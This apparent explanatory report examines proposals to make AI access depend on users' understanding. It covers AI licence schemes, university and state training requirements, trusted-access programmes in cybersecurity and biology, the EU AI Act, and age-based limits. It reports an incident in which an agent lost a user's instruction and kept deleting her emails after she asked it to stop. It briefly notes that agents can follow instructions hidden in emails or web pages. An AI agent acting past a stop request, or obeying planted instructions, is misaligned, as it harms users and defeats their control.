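# Making access to AI capabilities depend on what the user understands: proposals, precedents and evidence

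## What it means to make AI access depend on the user's understanding

A comprehension gate is a rule that withholds a capability, product or activity from people until they pass a test of their understanding. The theory test for drivers is a familiar example. In the past few years, some researchers, lawyers and teachers have proposed similar rules for artificial intelligence, and the idea has gained force as AI systems have begun to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that can browse the web, run code, send messages and spend money on its user's behalf. Anyone can start one with a one-sentence instruction, whether or not they know how it tends to fail. Most of the proposals have not been put into practice, but some universities and companies already run their own schemes.

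Anyone who makes access depend on understanding has to decide what the test covers, what passing unlocks and what happens after a failure. Suppose a bank customer wants an AI agent to pay her bills and move money between her accounts. The test might ask whether she knows that the agent can misread an invoice, that an email can contain hidden instructions that the agent will follow, and that she may not get a mistaken transfer back. Passing might unlock payments to anybody, or only small payments to companies she has paid before. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic analysis of agents that use their owners' accounts, favours the narrower permission, arguing that permission to compare products should not include permission to pay for them. In that paper the agent holds the certificate, but the same reasoning applies to its user. If she fails the test, the bank might refuse her for good,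 make her wait a week, or explain her mistakes and let her try again.

Some barriers demand less of the user than a test of understanding. A user can scroll past a warning label that says agents make mistakes, and ticking a box requires no knowledge. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Senate Bill 963* (2026), a chatbot bill introduced in May 2026, does not clearly separate ticking a box from passing a test. Users would have to take a step such as clicking an "I understand" button, and the process would also have to "confirm the user's understanding" of what the chatbot is and what its limits are. The bill gives no method for the second requirement, and a click cannot meet it. Commercial agents today mostly let users choose between ticking many boxes and ticking none. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five of these agents and found that their usual alternative to constant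 permission requests was to let AI guardrails decide.

An identity check establishes who the account holder is, which helps if somebody later has to trace a payment. An age check establishes that she is an adult. She can pass both and still wrongly believe that nobody can trick her agent. A comprehension test would also share some of these checks' problems. The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Congress meant chiefly to protect children, would require every chatbot user to go through an identity check, and IBTimes UK's *What Is GUARD Act?* points out that the bill has no clear procedure for people wrongly labelled as under age. People who fail a comprehension test because of a badly written question would also need a way to appeal.

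### From knowing a risk to acting on it

The case for a gate rests on a chain. The account holder knows that an email can carry hidden instructions. Weeks later, when the agent asks her to approve a payment to an unfamiliar company, she remembers this. Then she stops and checks, although she is late for work and the last forty requests were fine. A written test observes only the first link. The chance that her knowledge protects her is a product:

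$$P(\text{protected}) = P(\text{knows}) \times P(\text{recalls} \mid \text{knows}) \times P(\text{acts} \mid \text{recalls})$$

As an invented example, suppose that 90% of users know the risk, 70% of those recall it in time, and 70% of those act on it. Then the knowledge protects 44% of users. A test so strict that everyone admitted knows the risk would raise the figure only to 49%, because a gate works only if users also recall the risk in time and act on it.

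Some evidence suggests that the later links are the weak ones. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey, found that how closely software practitioners watch their agents depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and how much time and energy they have. These practitioners would probably do well in a test. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) calls the extreme case "approval fatigue", in which users click approve by reflex because the prompts never stop. As a remedy, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, proposes letting routine steps run without interruption and requiring a justification from the human overseer when the system meets something uncertain or unexpected. The check then happens at the moment of the payment, whereas a test might have been taken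 weeks earlier.

An incident in February 2026 complicates the chain further. Summer Yue, Meta's AI safety director, asked an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small practice inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the software condensed the conversation to make room and lost her instruction, according to the account that Willison (2026) reproduces. The agent kept going despite her repeated requests to stop. It deleted her emails, according to the headline of a press report cited in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026).

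This is a single case, and it can be read in two ways. Yue presumably knew more about such failures than any entry test would ask, and she still relied on a small trial that proved a poor guide. But she also gave the agent the safety instruction that a good course would teach, and the agent lost it. Even complete understanding doesn't help a user if the system drops that instruction.

### Pass marks and the two kinds of error

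The pass mark is the score at or above which a person gets through. Much depends on how the designer combines the parts of the test. The Straits Institute for Applied AI, which certifies people's skill in working with AI, uses a strict rule, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) writes as:

$$\text{pass} \iff \min_a S_a \geq \gamma$$

Here $S_a$ is the candidate's result in area $a$ and $\gamma$ is the pass mark, so the weakest area determines whether the candidate passes. An account holder who scores 95% on reading statements and 40% on irreversible payments averages 67.5%. With a pass mark of 60%, she would pass on the average but fail under this rule, which seems right if the gate is meant to control irreversible payments.

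A pass mark helps only if the test has predictive validity, meaning that its scores predict whether people will later use the system safely. Even then, some people who would have used it safely will fail and be wrongly blocked, and some who pass will be wrongly admitted and use it unsafely. The table shows a hypothetical group of 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 would use the system safely and 200 would not. The lower pass mark admits 85% of the safe applicants and 40% of the unsafe ones, while the higher pass mark admits 70% and 25%. In the last row, test results are unrelated to conduct, and 70% of each group pass.

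| | Wrongly blocked | Wrongly admitted | Unsafe share of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 | 200 | 20% |
| Lower pass mark | 120 | 80 | 10.5% |
| Higher pass mark | 240 | 50 | 8.2% |
| Test unrelated to conduct | 240 | 140 | 20% |

Raising the pass mark keeps out more unsafe users but also turns away more safe ones. The last row is the most worrying, because that gate would look strict and turn away 300 people but leave the remaining users exactly as risky as before. The table doesn't account for the possibility that a gate could also teach. If people study for the test and remember what they learn, some of the 200 unsafe users may become safe.

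### The AI Driver's Licence

The most detailed proposal for restricting access to AI in general is the "AI Driver's Licence", which a small group published online under the account name joshua w when OpenAI's GPT-4o was among the strongest models. It would cover systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. Before using one, a person would take a course on safety and ethics, pass an online exam and show identification. The group estimates that this would take five to twelve hours, and wants the price to be affordable at any income. A single class of licence would cover all these systems and last for life unless new models made a reassessment necessary.

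An international body such as the International Organization for Standardization would set the requirements. Independent organisations would run the exams and issue the licences. Companies that deploy the systems would have to check that their users hold a licence, and governments would audit both the issuers and the deployers and penalise those that break the rules. The scheme is modelled more on an online course in research ethics, which takes about five hours and which some institutions require before they share patient data, than on the driving test. The group estimates that learning to drive and passing the test in Britain takes three to six months and costs about $2,000.

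The proposers expect the licence to reduce, in particular, malicious use and accidents caused by human error in complex organisations. The expectation of fewer accidents is reasonable if people who know more act more carefully. The expectation of less malicious use is much harder to defend, because a fraudster can learn the syllabus as well as anyone and may find it useful. A background check would examine a person's history, but the proposers leave it out because it would add cost and delay and make the scheme less popular. The remaining safeguards against malicious use are the ethics teaching and a register of licence holders, which could help investigators afterwards.

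One reader objected early on that the state ultimately enforces any licence by force, that committees and pressure groups would fill the syllabus with arbitrary rules, and that established firms would use the licence to keep out competitors. The proposers themselves concede that users could turn to foreign systems or a black market, and that a licence does nothing to improve the model's own behaviour. They present competition between independent issuers as a strength, and expect the cheapest and most convenient licences to win. But an easy exam is a convenient one, so keeping the exams rigorous would depend on the auditors. It is also unclear whether the licence would apply to the account holder, since the EU category is based on fields of use such as healthcare and law enforcement, and an agent that pays household bills may well fall outside it. The proposers accept that the category needs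 to be reviewed.

Lighter versions of the driving analogy are common. Al Hamadi, in *Do we need a "License" to use AI chatbots like ChatGPT?*, wants users to learn about errors, privacy and misuse, but grants that not every user may need an official licence and that voluntary certification might be enough. A "digital driver's license" quoted in Briefly's *Do We Need a Driver's License to Use AI?* would require users to understand their own cognitive limits as well as the technology. Briefly's historical argument is shaky, because it opens with the American safety standards of 1966 and presents driver's licences as the solution, but those standards governed vehicles. Licences were already commonplace nationwide by the 1950s, as *High schoolers now need an AI driver's license too*, a teacher's case for an AI licence in schools, notes. The precedent therefore supports regulating the product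 at least as well as it supports testing the user, and it leaves open how well a driving test predicts safe driving.

### Students, companions and agents

*Before College Students Use AI, They Should Prove They Don't Need It* (Velinov, 2026) proposes a different requirement, that students show they can work without AI. Before starting a degree, they would spend a month reading, writing and arguing, largely without screens, on the model of a law school. They would then be assessed through supervised writing, oral examinations and other methods. Those who showed the required skills would earn a "Human Intelligence Certificate" and could use AI however they liked. Those who fell short would get more training and another attempt. Velinov compares the students to pilots, who must be able to fly the aircraft before they rely on the autopilot.

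The certificate tests whether people can work without AI, which only partly tests whether they understand it. It would show that the account holder can check a bank statement by hand, but not that she knows an agent can lose an instruction. Velinov answers that people who could have done the work themselves are best able to catch an AI's errors. This is plausible, but the piece reports no test of it. Velinov also admits that real verification is costly and inconvenient, and blames universities for being unwilling to accept that burden. On the wider question of whether training should come before access, *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) finds that evidence about the best restrictions is still limited.

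Proposals for companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, tend to stop just short of testing what users understand. Psychiatric Times (2026) recommends that users understand the risks before they opt in. *Suggested Safety Framework*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, would make every new user watch a video of about fifteen minutes and answer questions about past psychosis or bipolar disorder, with stricter safeguards for those who answer yes. It would not check whether users understood the video. North Carolina's bill goes further than most by requiring a disclosure of under 300 words and fresh consent at the start of each new interaction. The UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for S 624 (2025-2026)* (2025) describes an earlier bill from the same senator.

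Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won’t Protect Users From AI Companions*, praised that earlier bill as more robust than a bare notice, but their own evidence counts against relying on users' knowledge here. People attribute feelings to a chatbot even when they know it is a machine, an effect first observed in 1966, and for socially anxious users, knowing this can increase trust and self-disclosure. A user could therefore answer every question about the machine correctly and still grow dependent on it.

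Others object to putting the burden on users at all. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) argues that companies should have to prove companion bots safe before putting them back on the market. By contrast, ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over Regulation With State Legislation* (2025) opposes keeping children from chatbots and warns that children get around bans by using VPNs or their parents' details. A child could also use a parent's result to get past a test of understanding.

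The argument from users' ignorance is more direct for autonomous agents. *Autonomous License Compact*, posted on GitHub, contends that many people who run such systems do not know how to operate them safely, though the law in most places may hold them responsible for what the systems do. Bovell, in *Should AI Agents Require a License?*, considers licensing the agent instead. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev and colleagues want training for everyone who hands tasks to agents, receives tasks or oversees the work, so that people can judge what a system can do and recognise how it fails. But they mention required certification only for delegatees, the people or machines that receive a task. A user who hands a task to an agent would therefore get training, but only the agent would need a certificate.

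Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, leave the user's understanding out altogether. They sort AI systems into three tiers. Anyone may use the first, for learning, even anonymously. The second, for research and development, brings in registration, identity checks and monitoring as capability rises. The third, for the most powerful systems, is open only to vetted organisations and purposes. Regulators would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its declared use and safety record, and the highest rating would decide the tier:

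$$T = \max\{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S\}$$

An agent that asks the account holder to confirm each payment ranks low on the autonomy scale. One that manages her money for months with delegated authority ranks near the top, which pushes it towards the third tier even if its other abilities are modest. She could not gain access to it by studying. Toh and Jain acknowledge that their scheme concentrates capability among fewer people, depends on a young science of evaluation, and cannot stop developers elsewhere from publishing powerful models for anyone to download.

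## Choosing what to check: purpose, identity, skill or understanding

Whether studying should be enough to gain access depends on the harm the access check has to prevent. Suppose three people want to use an agent that can search a hospital's network for weaknesses. A thief wants to steal patient records. A trainee has the hospital's permission to test the network but has never run such a test and might accidentally crash the appointment system. An experienced tester has both permission and skill, but has only worked with ordinary software and does not know that an agent may obey instructions someone has planted in a web page.

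To stop the thief, the provider has to find out who the applicants are and what they want the agent for. It can ask for identification, ring the hospital and demand written proof that the hospital approved the work. The trainee would pass these checks, but a practical exam in which she had to test a dummy network without breaking it would expose her inexperience. The experienced tester would pass both the checks and the exam. He lacks a single piece of knowledge, which a comprehension test could identify and teach him in a few minutes.

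A comprehension test is suited to preventing accidents that people cause because they don't know about a hazard, provided that knowing about it is enough to avoid it. Knowing wasn't enough for Summer Yue, whose agent kept going after she told it to stop. She needed a quick way to shut it down, and a rehearsal might have prepared her for this better than any written question.

A provider can require several checks, but each one may turn away some honest users. If 90% of honest applicants pass each of three independent checks, only 73% pass all three.

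### Why attackers can pass a knowledge test

The objection to the AI Driver's Licence, that a fraudster can learn the syllabus as well as anyone, applies to every knowledge test. Let $m$ be the share of applicants with malicious plans, $p_m$ the chance that one of them passes, and $p_h$ the chance that an honest applicant passes. The malicious share of the people admitted is then:

$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{m\,p_m}{m\,p_m + (1-m)\,p_h}$$

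If both groups pass equally often, this equals $m$, so the gate leaves the malicious share unchanged. The share falls only if attackers fail more often than honest people, and there is little reason to expect that. Attackers can try again after failing, and they have more to gain than a curious user, who may give up after one attempt. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 applicants are malicious, and that 90% of these and 80% of the honest applicants pass. The gate turns away 198 honest people and one attacker, probably the least able of the ten, and the malicious share rises from 1% to 1.1%.

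A hard test might still do some good. An expert hacker can manage without AI, but a beginner may gain a great deal from it, so keeping beginners out could prevent more harm than these numbers suggest. That would take a difficult practical exam. A short quiz about the typical mistakes of agents would not be enough, and a beginner could ask a chatbot to explain the answers. Experts also gain from AI, because it lets them attack more targets at once. A register of people who have passed could help investigators, as the AI Driver's Licence proposal suggests, but that benefit comes from checking identities, not from the questions.

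### What Anthropic and OpenAI check in cybersecurity

AI companies have designed their own access checks mainly to stop malicious users. Anthropic and OpenAI both run trusted access programmes, which relax a model's safeguards for users whose identity and purpose the company has vetted. These programmes suit cybersecurity because defenders and attackers often make the same request. A penetration tester, whom an organisation asks to break into its systems and report the weaknesses, needs working attack code as much as a criminal does.

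Under rules updated on October 6, 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration tests, developing attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
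| Approved users | No default limit; an individual's approval covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Main evidence | Verified identity or business, description of the work | The same, plus proof of the team's standing and experience | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at present because of demand | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

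An independent researcher who wants Defense Access shows a passport or similar document, may have to take a live selfie, and describes the work. This process doesn't establish whether the researcher is skilled at it. Organisations also have to attest that they protect their accounts, and those requirements become stricter on December 15, 2026. At every tier, Anthropic bans some activities, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks. It normally retains data on what users do so that it can look for misuse after admitting them. Continued monitoring matters for detecting malice because people's intentions can change after they pass a check.

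Skill becomes relevant at the Red Team tier, named after teams that play the attacker in security exercises. A company's in-house red team must first prove that the company has a serious security programme, for example with a current security certificate or a scheme that has paid people to report bugs for at least a year. The team must also name its leader and confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must then supply one of three things: team members' certificates, such as the OSCP, public evidence of the team's work, or a redacted internal test report. An in-house team can therefore qualify without anybody having sat an exam. Government red teams must also supply one of these three things.

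Anthropic sets different requirements for commercial testing firms. An established firm needs one proof in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof must have been in business for at least a year, publish information about its services, and provide a recent report, contract or client reference. It also needs at least two testers with offensive security certificates. Anthropic is accepting the examinations these testers have passed in place of the firm's reputation, so small firms can qualify without being well known.

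The OSCP is a demanding certificate from the training company OffSec. Candidates have 23 hours and 45 minutes to break into machines on a private network while a proctor watches by webcam, then another 24 hours to write a professional report on how they did it. They need 70 points out of 100. Passing is strong evidence that someone can attack computers, but much weaker evidence that they can supervise an AI agent that does so, and Anthropic does not ask for any evidence of that. Not every user needs the certificate. Two certified testers could in principle help to open the tier to 75 users, although the firm must also attest that it carries out background checks. Firms that fail can reapply after seven days, and in the meantime they keep any lower tier they qualify for.

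OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak (formerly Trusted Access for Cyber), has two tiers as of November 2026, Blue and Red. An individual who wants Blue needs a paid plan and extra account security with a physical security key, and must pass an identity check, which excludes anyone under 18. OpenAI can withdraw approval from users who later switch off the extra security. The extra security protects against a thief taking over an honest researcher's account, a risk that testing the researcher's knowledge would not reduce.

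OpenAI asks organisations for identification and details of their professional use in its *Request Daybreak Access* form. It says there that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse, and that they work in combination with its other safeguards. The tiers also differ in which models they cover. In November 2026, the Blue tier reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but users needed the Red tier for reduced refusals on Astra.

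Vetting can also go wrong. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts and asked the users to apply again, with no guarantee of success. If verification fails, OpenAI's support staff cannot override the decision or give details of the checks behind it. With a written test, an examiner can tell people who fail which answers were wrong.

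### Biology: vetting the institution

In biology, OpenAI relies more heavily on institutions. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* (June 2026 version) requires a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. A cosmetics company, for example, would presumably struggle to justify studying a dangerous virus. On the form, the institution declares that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insiders who abuse their access, and a named person who oversees the programme. The institution must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. Most customers must also cover the costs if someone uses their access in a way that breaks the terms and a third party claims damages, which gives the institution a financial reason to supervise its scientists.

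OpenAI has a separate access programme for its specialised biology models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, as it stood in November 2026, the company verifies each organisation, asks about its research and intended use, and then decides between two tiers. Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and Research covers work at the frontier of biology. Discovery comes with stricter monitoring, and moving up to Research requires a further review. Laboratories at American universities can apply through their lead scientist, but one laboratory's approval does not extend to the rest of the university. Neither of these programmes lists an examination or a safety course among its conditions.

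Proposals for biological AI tools follow a similar logic. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, has proposed a framework for managed access, in which developers restrict the riskier tools to legitimate users. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) models its proposal on the checks banks make on customers to prevent money laundering. Research institutions would vouch for their own scientists, software would screen the tool's outputs for sequences that resemble known dangerous ones, and the provider would look for behaviour that does not match the declared research. These measures make sense if the main fear is that someone will deliberately build a weapon. They do less to stop an honest scientist from trusting a flawed protocol, so the laboratory's own safety training has to help with that risk.

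### Half-hour courses at universities

Several American universities now set conditions on access that come closer to a test of understanding. The University of Colorado signed a three-year agreement with OpenAI in January 2026 to provide ChatGPT Edu, a version of the chatbot with stronger privacy protections. Staff gained access on March 31, but students had to wait until August 14. Axios' *CU delays ChatGPT access for students* (2026) linked the delay to faculty concerns about the contract.

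At the Boulder campus, everybody must first complete a 30-minute online course. CU Boulder's *ChatGPT Edu* service page, as of November 2026, lists its topics as responsible use, privacy and data protection, the limitations of AI-generated content, and university policies. A faculty-led group wrote the current version after people on campus asked for more robust guidance, according to CU Boulder's *ChatGPT Edu now available to students, new training courses are live*. Staff who had already completed the earlier course had to take the new one by September 30. The university treated the old training as out of date after about five months, so the lifetime validity of the proposed AI Driver's Licence seems too optimistic.

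CU Boulder requires people to complete the course before they get access, and says the course "ensures understanding" of privacy, data protection and appropriate use. Its public descriptions don't mention a scored quiz or a pass mark, so completing the course could mean anything from answering hard questions to clicking through slides. Boulder also offers a longer, optional course on how generative AI works. That course seems more useful for understanding the technology, but it doesn't count towards access.

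The Colorado Springs campus, UCCS, has required its own AI literacy course since August 11, 2026. Existing users had until September 25 to complete it, after which the campus would suspend their access. Like Boulder's, the Colorado Springs instructions require completion but specify no pass mark. Enforcement can be simple, as a July setup guide that UCCS wrote for an earlier version of the training shows. The user signs in to a web page, software looks up the training record, usually in less than a minute, and the account is ready within about five more minutes. The Denver and Anschutz campuses also require students to take training before they get access, according to CU Denver's *CU ChatGPT Edu Available for Eligible Students in August* (2026).

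Washington University in St. Louis has a similar arrangement. Since March 2026, it has given ChatGPT Edu free to undergraduates who "successfully complete" a 30-minute module. The university's April 2026 description of the module lists only two lessons, one introducing generative AI and the other on using it responsibly, and mentions no test. The module is voluntary unless an instructor assigns it, and students can use Google's Gemini for Education without taking it.

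It is unclear whether any of these courses changes what people do. aiX Weekly (2026), a newsletter on AI in higher education, noted in August that the university in Colorado Springs can measure completion immediately, but would need a better measure and a longer follow-up to find out whether people's judgement has improved. CU Boulder collects data on how many messages each person sends, when that person was last active and how many tools he or she has used, but staff cannot normally read the conversations. These data could show whether people who took the course use ChatGPT more, but not whether they keep Social Security numbers out of it, as the university's rules require. A filter that counted attempts to paste in such numbers, before and after people took the course, would give better evidence.

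These gates also do not really withhold a capability, because a student who skips the course can use the public version of ChatGPT, as WashU acknowledges many of its students already do. The course controls access only to the more private product, so a student who skips it may stay with the less private one, which would be a poor result for a course about protecting data. It seems fairer to think of free access as a reward that gets students to take half an hour of training they would otherwise ignore.

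### Training for state employees

An employer is in a stronger position because it can forbid the alternatives. Colorado prohibited state employees from using any generative AI tool except Google's Gemini Advanced, according to rules its transport department (CDOT) described in November 2025. Under CDOT's *Access the SOC Learns Training Portal*, an employee had to explain the business need to a senior official, get approval and then take a course before receiving a licence. This combines a check on purpose with a training requirement, although the official judges whether the use would be helpful more than whether it would be malicious. The state's technology office reported 1,700 licences across twenty agencies (Colorado OIT, 2025).

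Pennsylvania requires its employees to take a course before they use generative AI at work. By April 2026 more than 3,000 had finished it, according to the state's *Timeline of AI Milestones*, and StateScoop reported that another 6,500 had enrolled. InnovateUS, which teaches public employees, provides the training. Its course on responsible AI has two parts, of 35 and 32 minutes.

Other states have set different requirements. When Indiana began offering Microsoft's Copilot Chat to all state staff, training was the only requirement, according to Government Technology's *Indiana Rolls Out GenAI for All State Staff — and Leadership*. Oregon encourages training for Copilot Chat but lets everybody use it. As of December 2026, the State of Oregon's *Artificial Intelligence* page requires a course for employees who hold a licence for the enhanced version, M365 Copilot. Linking the requirement to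 the more capable product is closer to the idea of unlocking capabilities step by step. New Jersey's rule was looser. In 2024, New Jersey Office of Innovation's *Generative AI in New Jersey State Government* told employees to "begin" the course before using the state's chatbot, and the course explained how to reach it.

New York announced in April 2026 that it was extending AI training to its whole workforce of more than 100,000, according to NYPPL's *Artificial Intelligence [AI] education and training now available* (2026). The announcement does not establish that employees must complete the training to get access. Massachusetts offers its employees ChatGPT with optional training, according to PSHRA, an association for public-sector human resources.

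None of these states' descriptions gives a pass mark, and the figures they publish are mostly counts of people and licences. *Lessons from Pennsylvania's Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025), the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's study of its first pilot, reports that more than 175 employees used ChatGPT, 136 of them gave feedback, and 85% of participants had a positive experience. But the participants were volunteers, whom the state calls unrepresentative, and enjoying a tool is different from using it safely. A more useful study might compare how often employees mishandle data in a state that requires training and in one that leaves it optional. That would measure conduct, though only roughly, because the states use different tools and have different workforces.

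### The European Union puts the duty on employers

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required companies that provide or deploy AI to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The measures had to take account of people's knowledge and experience and the setting in which they would use the system. The article did not require an exam or set a pass mark.

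The Act goes further for high-risk systems, such as those that help to select job applicants. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limitations and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence shows it is wrong. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for some systems.

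An employer can observe behaviour that an online quiz can't measure, such as how often a recruiter overrules a bad recommendation. It can also judge skill and understanding together, over months of real work. But a company in a hurry to use its new system has little reason to declare its own staff incompetent, and without a common test, outsiders would find it hard to show that they are. The Act also leaves out people who use AI for private purposes, because it does not count them as deployers, so the bank customer who wants an agent to pay her bills would have no duty under it to learn anything.

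## Deciding whether age can stand in for understanding

Suppose the bank customer has a 16-year-old son. He wants an agent to manage the wages from his Saturday job, and he likes talking to a companion chatbot late at night. The providers could test what he understands about each product, or they could check his age. Lawmakers usually prefer age as a proxy, an easily checked fact that takes the place of understanding. Checking his birth certificate takes seconds, nobody has to write or mark a test, and the boy can't dispute the result.

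The drawback of age limits is that people of the same age differ in competence. In *Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children*, Hein, De Vries and colleagues (2015) defend age limits as efficient, but point out that any fixed limit admits some incompetent people above it and blocks some competent people below it.

The more closely ability follows age, the fewer people an age limit misclassifies. *Introducing an adolescent cognitive maturity index* describes a study that followed 141 children between the ages of 11 and 18 and estimated their ages from tests of self-control, risky decisions and emotional processing. The estimates correlated with the children's real ages at 0.71, so the two shared about half of their variation. With that much variation left over, some 14-year-olds could well be more mature than some 17-year-olds.

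American lawmakers set different minimum ages for different activities. People can generally drive before they turn 18, but can't buy alcohol until 21. This makes sense if the activities call for different abilities that mature at different times.

### Reasoning matures before self-control

Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Adolescents’ Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*, tested more than 5,200 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries, including China, Kenya, Sweden and the United States. They measured reasoning in calm conditions by asking participants to repeat digits backwards, complete a memory task and produce as many words as they could in a minute. They also measured what they call psychosocial maturity, the ability to restrain oneself in emotional, exciting or risky situations. They tested this with questions about resisting friends'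 influence, choices between rewards now and later, a gambling game, and a puzzle that rewards thinking before the first move.

Scores on the calm reasoning tasks rose steeply until about 16 and then changed little, while psychosocial maturity kept rising beyond 18. Icenogle and colleagues therefore recommend an age limit of 16 for decisions that people can make without time pressure, strong emotion or coercion, and a limit of 18 or older for situations in which immaturity may distort their judgement. The lower age would apply when the boy sets a spending limit for his agent at the kitchen table, and the higher one would probably apply when a chatbot tells him at one in the morning that it misses him.

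The later age limit is much harder to set. Age accounted for only 9% of the variation in psychosocial maturity, and the study found no significant relationship between the two in Jordan or Kenya. Any age limit based on self-control would therefore admit many impulsive adults and block many sensible teenagers. The study also compared different people at each age instead of following the same people over time, and its gambling game, played in front of a researcher, was a fairly mild temptation.

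Other studies give later ages. *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood* (Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues, 2023) combined four American datasets covering 10,766 people aged 8 to 35. Performance on 23 measures of planning, working memory and the ability to suppress an automatic response improved quickly between 10 and 15, then more slowly, and reached adult levels at 18 to 20. These ages may be later than 16 because many of the tasks measured speed and impulse control. *Around the World, Adolescence Is a Time of Heightened Sensation Seeking* reports that the appetite for thrills peaks at 19 and that self-regulation levels off only between 23 and 26, which would make 18 a questionable age at which to stop protecting people from temptation.

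### Gillick competence and mature minors

English law lets a child under 16 consent to medical treatment if he or she has "sufficient understanding and intelligence" to make the decision. Lord Scarman set out this test, known as Gillick competence, in 1985, when the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled against Victoria Gillick by three votes to two. She had challenged government guidance that let doctors give contraceptive advice to girls under 16, in some cases without their parents' knowledge. *My child, my choice*, an article from the doctors' defence organisation MDDUS, explains that the doctor judges competence separately for each treatment, so the same child may be able to consent to one treatment but not another.

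In House of Lords' *Gillick v. West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority and Anr* (1985), Lord Fraser set five conditions for giving a girl contraceptive advice or treatment without her parents' consent, and her understanding was only the first. The doctor must also have failed to persuade her to involve her parents, and must believe that she is very likely to have sex with or without contraception, that her health is likely to suffer without the advice or treatment, and that her best interests require it. Lord Fraser was comparing treatment with what would happen if the doctor refused. He also warned that some girls would not seek advice if doctors had to tell their parents. Someone designing access rules for AI could make the same comparison, because a 15-year-old whom one chatbot company turns away may move to a less careful one.

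In the United States, parents usually make medical decisions for children under 18. Some states accept the mature-minor doctrine, which lets a sufficiently mature minor consent to some treatment alone. Tennessee's Supreme Court adopted a version in 1987 that presumes children between 7 and 14 lack the capacity to consent and those over 14 have it, but evidence about the individual can overturn either presumption. Medical research has a narrower exception. *Observational research with adolescents* reports that a US national commission considered parental permission unnecessary for "mature minors" if a study carries no more than minimal risk.

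Individual assessment depends on the assessor, and the evidence on doctors is discouraging. Hein and colleagues report that unstructured judgements of competence have been unreliable. *Assessing children's competence to consent in research by a standardized tool* reports that doctors and researchers also tend to call a child competent when they agree with the child's decision. *The Requirement for Trans and Gender Diverse Youth to Seek Court Approval* describes an Australian court case in which a medical expert doubted that a 16-year-old could consent to irreversible hormone treatment, adding that most minors could not fully understand its implications over a lifetime. The expert made exactly the same comments in a later case. An assessor who thinks this way comes close to applying their own age limit instead of assessing the individual.

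A structured interview seems to work better. Dutch researchers adapted one from adult capacity assessments and tried it on 161 patients aged 6 to 18 whose hospitals had invited them to join medical studies. In 15 to 20 minutes, the interviewer explains the study, then scores how well the child understands it, relates it to their own situation, reasons about it and expresses a choice. Children aged 11.2 and over were generally competent, and those aged 9.6 and under were not. The scores were reproducible and mostly agreed with experts' judgements.

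However, the study compared the test with those experts' judgements, so it shows that a structured test can reproduce expert opinion, not that children who pass make better decisions. Hein and colleagues want the result replicated in new data. They propose requiring consent from both the child and the parents from the age of 12. Assessors would interview only children between 10 and 12 and older children whose condition might impair their judgement. This saves effort by reserving the test for children whose age is a poor guide to their competence.

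### The GUARD Act and other age rules for chatbots

Recent American bills on chatbots rely mainly on age checks, parental controls and limits on what the products may do. The GUARD Act began in October 2025 as a plan to verify the age of every chatbot user. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 on April 30, 2026, IBTimes UK reported. *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2026), the text that reached the full Senate on May 11, would require age checks only for AI companions. These are chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, for example by expressing affection for the user or playing a lasting character. The son's payments agent would probably fall outside the definition.

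Companies would have to freeze existing companion accounts until each user proves they are an adult, and repeat the check periodically. They could rely on a government identity document, or on age information that a bank, app store or operating system has already taken from such a document. Asking for a date of birth would not be enough. Anyone the check classifies as a minor would lose access. Companies could face a penalty of up to $250,000 for each violation. The narrower bill still has no appeal for adults misclassified as minors, and no exception for minors whose parents approve. The full Senate can now vote on it, according to Duball's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*. U.S. Congress' *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026) is its counterpart in the House.

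Other federal bills leave more to parents or concentrate on the product:

- The CHATBOT Act would require parental consent before a teenager uses a chatbot. Companies would have to offer parents a "family account" with a full record of the teenager's conversations, and for children under 13 this account would be the only way in.
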